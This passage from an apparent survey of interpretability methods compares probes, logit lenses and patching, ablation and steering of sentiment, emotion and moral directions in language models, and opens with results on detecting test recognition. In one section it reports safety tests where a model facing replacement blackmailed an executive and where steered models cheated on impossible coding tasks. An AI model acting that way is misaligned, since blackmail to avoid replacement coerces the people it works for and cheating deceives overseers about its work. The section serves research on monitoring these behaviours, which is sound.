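| Reasoning puzzles | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| Harmful requests with hints of a test | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Edited tasks with hints of a test | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median AUC | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

With one word list, the lens seems to give almost no information about whether the model has recognised a test, but with the extended list it beats every probe. The two scores may differ in more than their words, because the extended score is a difference between two groups of words. Its result of 0.717 is also probably too high, because it was the best of 22 candidates on these same prompts. The best probe was chosen the same way, but from only ten candidates.

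The results for the puzzles are also doubtful because each puzzle prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without the puzzles, the medians would be 0.519 for the published list, 0.657 for the extended list and 0.527 for the best probe.

The probes probably did badly because of their training data. Four were trained on pairs of prompts that stated whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and their median AUCs were only 0.45 to 0.56. The others were trained on cases where the original model had mentioned a test in its reasoning, which may not resemble cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. The maze probes, by contrast, were trained and tested on the same kind of label.

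### Choosing between a lens and a probe

A lens is enough to find where in a text or at which layer a concept appears, if the concept has common one-token words. It also works for comparing a minimal pair at one layer. It may be the only option when no labelled texts are available, as long as several word lists lead to the same conclusion.

A probe is the better choice for finding a concept's value in a middle layer, or when the concept has no suitable words. It requires labels that mean what the researcher intends, which are hard to get for moral stance because people disagree about the labels. Researchers can also combine the two methods, using loudness to find promising positions and a probe to read the value there.

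Anyone reporting a probe should say where the labels came from and how else the two groups of texts differed. Readers also need to know the layer and token position, how many alternatives the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them. A probe's score on texts like those used in training means little without its score on a different kind of text and the score of a simple classifier that uses only text length or word counts.

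Besides measuring accuracy, Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at its positive or negative extreme while their model wrote. The model then produced reviews with the corresponding sentiment, which is evidence that the neuron influences what the model writes.

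## Testing whether the model uses the sentiment that was read

A hidden state can contain information about sentiment that has no effect on the next word, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the information it reads influences the output the way the sentiment neuron did.

Suppose the toy model's final hidden state is (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) after the hostile restaurant review, as before, and (1.0, 2.0, −0.5) after a favourable one. A probe could tell the two reviews apart by the third number alone, even though that number has no effect on the logits of "good" and "bad". This also happens in real models. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of GPT-2 XL in which activity that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on predictions involving that concept.

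To find out whether a model uses what a probe or lens reads, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

All three tests begin with a direction *d* of length one. The reading of the hidden state *h* along *d* is the dot product *h* · *d*.

Directional patching needs two prompts with opposite sentiment. The researcher runs the model on both and records the two readings. They then run the first prompt again, replace its reading with the one from the second prompt, and let the later layers finish the computation:

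patched state = *h* + (second prompt's reading − first prompt's reading) × *d*

The result is usually a percentage. It is 0% if the logit difference stays the same and 100% if it changes as much as it would if the second prompt replaced the first.

Ablation removes the reading, and the researcher measures how much worse the model does at the task:

ablated state = *h* − (*h* · *d*) × *d*

Steering adds a chosen amount *c* of the direction, often while the model writes a longer text:

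steered state = *h* + *c* × *d*

Here is what the tests do to the toy model's hostile review, leaving out normalisation.

| Test | Logit difference, direction (0, 1, 0) | Logit difference, direction (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Patching from the favourable review | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| Ablation | 0 | −4.0 |
| Steering with *c* = 3 | +2.0 | −4.0 |

Patching inserts a reading that a real prompt produced, so it stays fairly close to the model's normal operation. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction, although later layers can compensate for its loss. Any large disturbance might also lower accuracy, so researchers repeat the ablation with random directions. Steering shows what effects a direction can have, but these may differ from its normal effects because steering can push a hidden state further than any text would.

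### A sentiment direction in small models

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) applied all three tests to sentiment in the smallest GPT-2 model and in Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small and old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the study is still the best worked example of the method.

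Each toy prompt gave an opinion of a film, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and ended with the unfinished sentence "Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. The score for the next word was the average logit of five positive words, such as "great" and "perfect", minus the average for five negative ones, such as "terrible" and "awful". Of the 85 adjectives, 55 were used to find the direction and 30 to test it.

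They took the hidden states at the adjective and found a direction in five ways. Two were difference of means and logistic regression, which researchers also use to train probes. The other three were:

- K-means sorts the states into two groups without labels and takes the step from one group's centre to the other's.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the states vary most, also without labels.
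- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the logit difference as much as possible.

In GPT-2's first layer, the directions from logistic regression and difference of means were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair was DAS and k-means, at 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five directions are noisy versions of one direction. That is plausible, but all five came from the same adjectives, so they would also agree if the positive and negative adjectives differed in something besides sentiment. A similarity of 0.73 is an angle of about 43 degrees, so the directions could still have different effects.

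The direction responded to more than single words. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the reading at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2. With the DAS direction, the reading changed sign between the two layers in 96% of the examples.

They then patched each direction in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. For real text, they put phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into the prompt "Review Text: …, Review Sentiment:" and compared the answers "Positive" and "Negative". They kept only phrases that the model classified correctly and made 460 pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and the same number of tokens. A flip is a change in the model's preferred answer.

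| Method | Toy prompts: change in logit difference | Toy prompts: flips | Real reviews: change in logit difference | Real reviews: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

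Every method did far better than a random direction, even on real reviews with new answer words. This is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions. It is much weaker evidence that sentiment is a single direction, because the best method produced less than half of the full change on real reviews. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

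Part of the drop may occur because two real phrases can have their emotive words in different places, while two toy prompts differ only in an adjective and a verb at matching positions. Some of the sentiment may also lie along other directions, but letting DAS patch three directions at once didn't help. The toy score stayed about the same, at 110.2%, but the score on real reviews fell to 35.9%, probably because the added directions fitted peculiarities of the toy prompts.

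The researchers also ended real reviews with "Overall the movie was very" and compared "good" with "bad". The effect was usually largest when they found and patched the direction in a layer near the middle. They argue that a direction recording only the tone of individual words should work best in the first or last layer.

For the steering test, the researchers gave GPT-2 the start of an enthusiastic review and subtracted increasing multiples of the direction in the first layer. The continuations gradually became more negative and stayed fairly coherent. They were wary of pushing the model into unnatural states, but found the smooth change, together with the patching results, reassuring.

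### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues ran the ablation on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, using real reviews that contained a comma. They kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

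They then removed the direction only at commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information from the surrounding words there. When they instead replaced the whole hidden state at each comma with the average state for commas, accuracy fell by 19 points. Most of the information the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

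They examined this storage more closely with short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The stories end with a phrase such as "John feels very", and the score is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". They froze the attention weights so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas, then patched the heads' value vectors, which carry the information a head copies from a token. Patching the words before the commas, such as "John hates parties", lowered the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the commas lowered it by 37%, and patching both lowered it by 75%.

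The stored summaries mattered more in longer texts. When no irrelevant text separated the descriptions from the end of the story, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text, the ratio rose to 1.15. A researcher who takes readings only at words like "terrible" could therefore miss much of the information that the model uses later.

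### When one direction does more than the whole state

The comparison between the five methods is partly circular, because Tigges and colleagues trained the DAS direction to change the logit difference and then ranked the methods by how much they changed it. Testing on new adjectives shows that DAS hadn't just memorised the training words, but it was still the only method trained to change the logit difference.

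It also seems odd that changing one direction could score 109.8%, more than replacing the whole hidden state that contains it. If we replace the whole state at every position of one layer, the score must be 100%, because the later layers receive exactly what they would receive from the other prompt.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how patching along one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole state. In a simple example, a hidden state has two numbers, and the score is their sum. Changing the review raises the first number by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so replacing the whole state raises the score by 1. If we instead patch along *d* = (0.92, 0.38), the change in the state, (1, 0), has a dot product of 0.92 with *d*. The patch therefore adds 0.92 × *d*, or about (0.85, 0.35), which raises the score by about 1.2. The effect is larger because the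 patch also raises the second number, which changing the review never does.

Patching along the direction at right angles to *d* would lower the score by 0.2, so the two effects add up to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching the parts always add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to select such a part.

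The excess can be large. They trained a DAS direction in the final hidden state of a small Qwen2.5 model, using film reviews built from the templates of Tigges and colleagues. Patching that direction changed the log-odds of "terrible" over "great" by 2.98 times as much as changing the review did. Across 14 models and many tasks, DAS came close to the true effect when they trained it to match that effect instead of rewarding a larger one, and kept everything else the same.

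The published 109.8% is a weak example of the problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code, they got 114.7% for the same model, with a 95% range from 85.0% to 137.4%. The range included 100% in six of seven models and lay below 100% in the seventh. The original code also trained the direction at the adjective but patched it at every position, so the training didn't directly maximise the published score. The 9.8 points above 100% could therefore be chance.

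The circularity still matters for the figures on real reviews. The difference of means, unlike DAS, was not fitted to the logit difference, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests inside six small models, its effects were close to those of replacing the whole state. Its estimate that 27.5% of the effect on real reviews runs along a sentiment direction is therefore safer than the 47.0% from DAS.

They recommend that researchers always report the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place. If a learned direction has a larger effect, the excess comes from training the direction. If replacing the whole state has no effect, the effect of a learned direction isn't evidence that the model uses the state at that place. For example, they varied the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very" and patched the state at the word "very" in layer 12 of the small Qwen model.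 Replacing the whole state had almost no effect, but patching a learned direction produced 49% of the effect of changing the sentence.

They also suggest repeating the patch with the attention weights frozen. At the word "cherished" in one film review, patching along a learned direction had 8.5 times the effect of replacing the whole state, and freezing attention removed 89% of that effect. The patch had mostly worked by changing how much later heads attended to the word.

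### The dispute over patched directions

A direction can also be misleading even when its effect is the right size. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. They call the first number disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

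Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, but only because the difference in the disconnected number has activated the dormant one, which the network never normally uses. The result could therefore mislead us into thinking we had found where the network stores its input.

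Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching the direction in the neurons of one feed-forward block lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the activity of all the block's neurons raised it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

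Wu and colleagues, who include inventors of DAS, object to the word "illusion" and to this test. In the copying network, raising the third number by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. So even the direction of the third number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful, has a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, changing the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction too.

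Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A percentage change in logit difference can exaggerate a tiny effect. If the probability of one name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but that name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues defended the measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one answer, so three parts with effects of this size could together change it. In a factual recall experiment, they also fitted and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably reply that such a direction only learns to return the other answer, and that researchers should test on examples they didn't use for training.

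Wu and colleagues are right that removing the ignored part is not a decisive test. But the model's normal behavior does not easily explain why the effect is 46.7% for one direction and −8% for all the neurons. This comparison can't settle every case either, because in the copying network the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

The objection applies less strongly to the sentiment direction, which lies in the residual stream rather than among the neurons of one block. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. Their direction for name order in the residual stream lowered the model's preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. The best reason to think that the model uses the sentiment direction is that simple methods such as difference of means also find one that works on new text, without searching for an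 effect on the output.

### Emotion directions in newer models

Later work has repeated these tests on larger models and on specific emotions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, at every layer and token. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered accuracy on single-sentence film reviews by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of three models. The drop is close to the 38 points in Pythia, although the tasks and directions differ. The paper claims to have found only a direction in the hidden states, not the mechanism that uses it.

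*Negative Before Positive* (2026) used patching to find the layers that carry valence in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The paper notes that patching a whole layer doesn't prove that the layer represents valence along an adjustable direction, so it also steered the models on 50 neutral prompts. Adding the valence direction raised the average valence score in every model, and subtracting it made the score more negative on 70% to 84% of the prompts.

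Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion directions they had computed from stories. They had first removed from them the main directions along which hidden states vary in emotionally neutral text, to filter out some unrelated differences. The resulting directions raised the logits of fitting words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" direction.

The study had already rated how much the model preferred each of 64 activities. The researchers then steered the model at the tokens describing half of these activities. The "blissful" direction raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the unsteered readings had predicted the ratings. This agreement across many directions is stronger evidence than a single successful steering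 experiment.

The same directions changed what the model did in safety tests. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and received information that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, scaled to 5% of the typical length of a hidden state, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" direction also lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

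Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the difference between positive and negative sentiment doesn't fully explain these results. Adding a little anger raised the blackmail rate, but adding more lowered it, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate at high strength could have concluded that anger made the model safer.

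In another test, the researchers gave the model coding tasks with impossible requirements. As they raised the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so a sentiment score of its text would not have shown the change.

A steering experiment also has to show that the effect is specific to the concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) steered a Qwen model that reads images. The model's judgement of a person's emotion changed for 47% of the images on average, while its judgement of their gender changed for only 2%. If steering had only made the model's answers less reliable in general, it should have affected both judgements.

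The size of the push matters too, because hidden states vary in length between models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses, as each model's maximum, the strongest push that visibly shifts the tone while keeping the text coherent, and gives the comparison directions the same length. For ablation, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes only enough of the emotion component to match the change from removing random directions. It cautions that two changes of equal size can still have different effects in later layers.

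### Predicting where steering will work

Steering fails for some concepts and layers, and researchers usually find out which by trial and error. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes checking with the logit lens before steering. For each layer, Billa computes the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

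To test the prediction, Billa built small sets of prompts, each with two groups of answers. The steering direction was the average hidden state for prompts with a target answer minus the average for the others. Billa added this direction to the hidden states for prompts with a different answer and measured how much the probability of the target rose. Across 24 sets and five models, the rank correlation between the lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

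Billa distinguishes three cases, listed in the table below. The trained network there is a small one that corrects the hidden state before the model's output step.

| Logit lens | Trained network | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer | Usually finds it too | Adding a difference of means should work |
| Doesn't find it | Finds it | The concept is present, but a difference of means should fail |
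| Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | No steering method should work |

To the extent that the later layers pass on the added direction unchanged, its effect on a word is its dot product with that word's vector. The lens applies the same vectors, so it indicates whether the direction will favour the intended words. On factual prompts, the lens found no answers in the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, although the trained network found most of them. Steering in that layer had no effect, but steering in a late layer worked.

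The correlation across concepts depends on careful prompt design. It was only 0.18, and not statistically significant, for five looser sets of prompts that varied in format and number of possible answers. Depth explains part of the correlation across layers within a set, since lens accuracy and steering effects both grow towards the output. For the same five sets, this correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth, though the two figures use slightly different measures.

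The lens and the steering score both depend on the vectors of the answer words, so this method predicts changes in the next word better than changes in behaviour. Billa found that a middle layer worked well for steering a model's refusals, and attributed this to how well the direction separated the two kinds of prompt, not to lens accuracy. The sentiment direction in Pythia also generalised best near the middle. A researcher studying sentiment should therefore try both a middle layer and the layer chosen with the lens, and compare them on texts that were not used to find the direction.

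## Checking that a reading of moral stance measures morality

Patching and steering show whether a direction or an attention head changes a model's answers, but not whether it has anything to do with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Suppose copying one head's output from a similar prompt changes the likely next word from "justified" to "wrong". The head could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of what people do (including whether it is polite or sensible), or just to the word "morally".

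Moral prompts alone can't separate these explanations, because each prompt has moral content, asks for a verdict and contains the cue word. Most earlier studies compared good acts with bad ones, or moral texts with neutral ones, and neither comparison rules out all the alternatives.

### What earlier moral readings compared

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a moral direction in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They used a version that turns a sentence into one vector. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and took the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. A phrase's position along this direction was its moral score, scaled so that "killing people" scored −1.

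The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. The direction also picked the acceptable scenario in 84% of contrasting pairs from ETHICS, a benchmark of short everyday situations with moral labels. But with randomly chosen verbs, the scores had at best a moderate correlation with people's answers.

These results don't show that the direction is specifically moral, because people also use "Should I" to ask what is sensible. Nearly everyone in both groups said yes to having savings, which few people would call a moral duty. A direction for advisable behaviour would have matched these answers too. Some scores also didn't fit the participants' answers. "Eating meat" got −0.6, although the students were evenly split and most of the online participants approved.

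In a follow-up co-written with Schramowski, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) found that the direction relies heavily on single words. "Traitors like you!" got a positive score in English, probably because of "like you", while the German equivalent got a negative one. A multilingual model gave a positive score to "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", presumably because of the English word "gift". The method also scores morally neutral sentences, and those scores can be close to random. It worked poorly on most models until the researchers trained them further to produce sentence vectors. For their English model, this training raised the correlation with people's answers from −0.13 to 0.86, so the direction may depend a good deal on this training.

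Later studies followed Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each concern in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for about 200 scenarios per concern and subtracted the average for the other concerns, or for breaches of social convention. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, steering along the direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

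The comparison with social conventions makes this study better controlled than most. But both sets of scenarios describe violations, so the directions distinguish one kind of wrongdoing from another and don't measure approval. They also separated everyday text only modestly. On Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern, the researchers report an AUC above 0.55 (guessing gives 0.5) for every combination of base model and concern, using the best layer for each.

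*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses six probes, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, to separate moral sentences from neutral ones with matching length, structure and topic. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer of a model with about one billion parameters, though on small test sets. Reblitz-Richardson calls the detection of moral content "a low bar" and looks instead at the angles between the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and sentiment.

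The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional charge, since a sentence about cruelty is also more upsetting than its neutral counterpart. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control for emotional charge but leaves it for later work. In another control, the six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences instead of matched ones. Their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, so probes can share a direction simply because they share neutral sentences.

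Researchers can also label a model's parts using automatic descriptions of the texts that activate them. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 moral prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* and found that about 5% of the neurons their tool listed had descriptions related to ethics. They caution that this percentage doesn't measure how much ethics matters to the answer. A neuron's label doesn't show how much the neuron affects the verdict, so neurons without an ethical label may still have a large effect.

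### Minimal pairs for moral and other norms

To separate the explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers intended. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which enough annotators agreed with them about which phrase was better and by what kind of standard. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

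| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |
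| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

They showed the pairs to seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and to their chat versions. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". Each prompt began with two example sentences, in which a sunny day was called good and a flat tire bad, so that the models would continue with a verdict even without the word "morally".

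The score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. The gap for a pair is the better version's score minus the worse version's, so it can't exceed 2. These are the median gaps over the 14 models:

| Prompt ends in | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
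| "is" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Without the cue word "morally", the score responds almost as strongly to a failed harvest as to mocking a child, so it measures good and bad in general. With the cue word, the gap for moral pairs exceeds the gap for other norms by 0.31, up from 0.03 without it. But the score is still clearly higher for a good harvest than for a failed one, although a harvest can't be moral or immoral. A large gap on moral pairs therefore doesn't prove that the score measures morality.

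### The attention heads behind a moral answer

The researchers had already used 73 other moral pairs to select ten heads in each model that seemed to be specific to morality. On the new pairs, they ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this for every head and converted the changes into shares:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

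Converting each head's effect to a share of the total matters because nearly all heads can have larger effects on one set of prompts than on another. Suppose one head changes the score by 0.06 on a moral pair, where the effects of all heads add up to 0.60, and by 0.03 on an etiquette pair, where they add up to 0.30. The head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share is 10% on both, so its effect is not specific to morality.

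The main result is the ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms. If the heads respond to moral content, this ratio should be clearly above 1 whether or not the prompt contains "morally". If they contribute to judgments by any norm, it should be close to 1. If they respond to the word "morally" itself, their share should drop to that of randomly chosen heads when the word is missing.

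Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the cue word (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, a range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too close to 1 to count the heads as specific to morality. Without the cue word, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they don't depend on the word. The evidence therefore favours the heads having a general role in evaluation.

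Removing the ten heads' contribution, by replacing their outputs with their averages, led to the same conclusion. With the cue word, the gap shrank by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without it, the gap shrank by 18% and 21%, respectively. If the model used these heads only for moral judgment, the gap would have shrunk much more on the moral pairs than on the others.

Even "judgment by a norm" was too narrow a description. The heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things. The researchers therefore wrote 58 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue word, the heads' share of the effect was the same on these pairs as on pairs about norms, even though people aren't blamed for losing a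 raffle. With the cue word, the share was about halfway between those for norm pairs and descriptive pairs about things.

The heads also matter for text that the researchers didn't write. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. This makes it unlikely that the heads matter only for the wording of the pairs. The test can't show whether they are specific to morality, because it had no comparable scenarios about manners or prudence.

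The finding applies to judgments that a model expresses with evaluative words. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a pair by answering A or B, only about half showed a larger effect from removing the heads than from removing any of the random sets. The study also used short English phrases and gave the chat models plain text to complete instead of a conversation.

### Features that detect the word "morally"

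Sparse autoencoder features are even easier to mislabel. Liga and colleagues tested 14 feature dictionaries, first selecting features that distinguished moral pairs ending in "is morally" from neutral pairs with other endings. These features would look moral to anyone who checked them on more prompts of the same kind, even if they only detected the ending.

On the new pairs, the features responded mostly to the ending. When a descriptive phrase ended in "is morally", their average activation was 70% to 99% of its level for moral phrases with the same ending. When a moral phrase ended in just "is", it fell to between 1% and 33% of that level. For example, the features were active for a sentence about a harvest when it ended in "morally", and nearly inactive for one about mocking a child when it didn't.

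Other cue words gave intermediate results. The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically" as with "morally", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". When the cue was moved to the start of the sentence, as "Morally speaking", the features were hardly more active than with no cue, so they mainly detect a word at the position where the researcher takes the reading.

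The researchers also searched the new pairs for features that distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms. When the prompt included "morally", 12 of the 14 dictionaries yielded more of these features than features that distinguish one group of other norms from another. Without the word, only three did. "Morally" may bring out something specific to moral content, or it may just fit the moral pairs better than the others, and the researchers couldn't tell which from this experiment. The dictionaries also capture little of what changes between the two versions of a pair, so a model may well contain moral information that they miss.

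### A direction for every kind of verdict

A steering experiment can mislead in the same way. Liga and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on the acceptable and unacceptable versions in pairs about other norms. They then added this difference at the last token of other prompts, three quarters of the way through the layers.

The direction raised the scores of moral phrases, phrases about other norms and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40% to 240% of the usual gap. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Someone who tested that second direction only on moral prompts would see the verdicts change as expected and might call it the model's moral stance, although it would probably also raise the scores of non-moral phrases, such as a description of a drought.

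### Information about the kind of norm

However, the models do distinguish moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues gave the models five example sentences, followed by a phrase ending in "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "manners" and "safety" coming next. The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

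The distinction between moral and other norms is present in the models even when the prompt contains no question about it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers applied a Jacobian lens to prompts that ended in "is". At the best layer, the lens probability of moral words separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99.

The lens's direction for the moral words also has a small effect on the verdict. Removing it, or exchanging it for another norm's, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. The gap on other pairs fell by less or not at all. This difference is the study's best evidence for a component specific to moral judgment. The researchers can't have fitted the direction to the pairs they tested it on, because it came from the lens and a list of category words.

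A classifier could also identify from the ten heads' output which of the five standards a pair belonged to, with a median accuracy of 83%. But it did equally well on the output of ten random heads, and the ten selected heads accounted for nearly the same share of the effect for every standard. A probe on these heads would therefore have been accurate without showing what they do.

The category might still reflect only vocabulary, since moral pairs are more likely to mention things like crying children. To test this, the researchers wrote 23 "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked the moral version 90% of the time. The verdicts differed less consistently. The gap was larger for the moral version in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none.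 Language models checked the twins' labels, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence from the main pairs.

### Moral goodness mixed with other kinds of good

If a model uses the same parts for moral and other verdicts, one kind of value might affect the measurement of another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. In one set of sentences, they described each action with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another, they added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. The models rated morality and grammar in the first set, and the morality of the action and the price of the object in the second.

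People rated grammar almost independently of morality, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Several larger commercial models rated grammar well, but morality affected their estimates of price. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the morality of the action and about 0.6 with the real price. No people rated the prices, so we don't know whether they would make a similar mistake.

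The effect was one-sided, since the models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. These ratings also had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with people's. Asking explicitly for a moral rating therefore works well, at least for acts as clear-cut as these. A reading that doesn't name the standard, such as a comparison of "good" and "bad", is riskier because moral content can change it when the researcher meant to measure something else.

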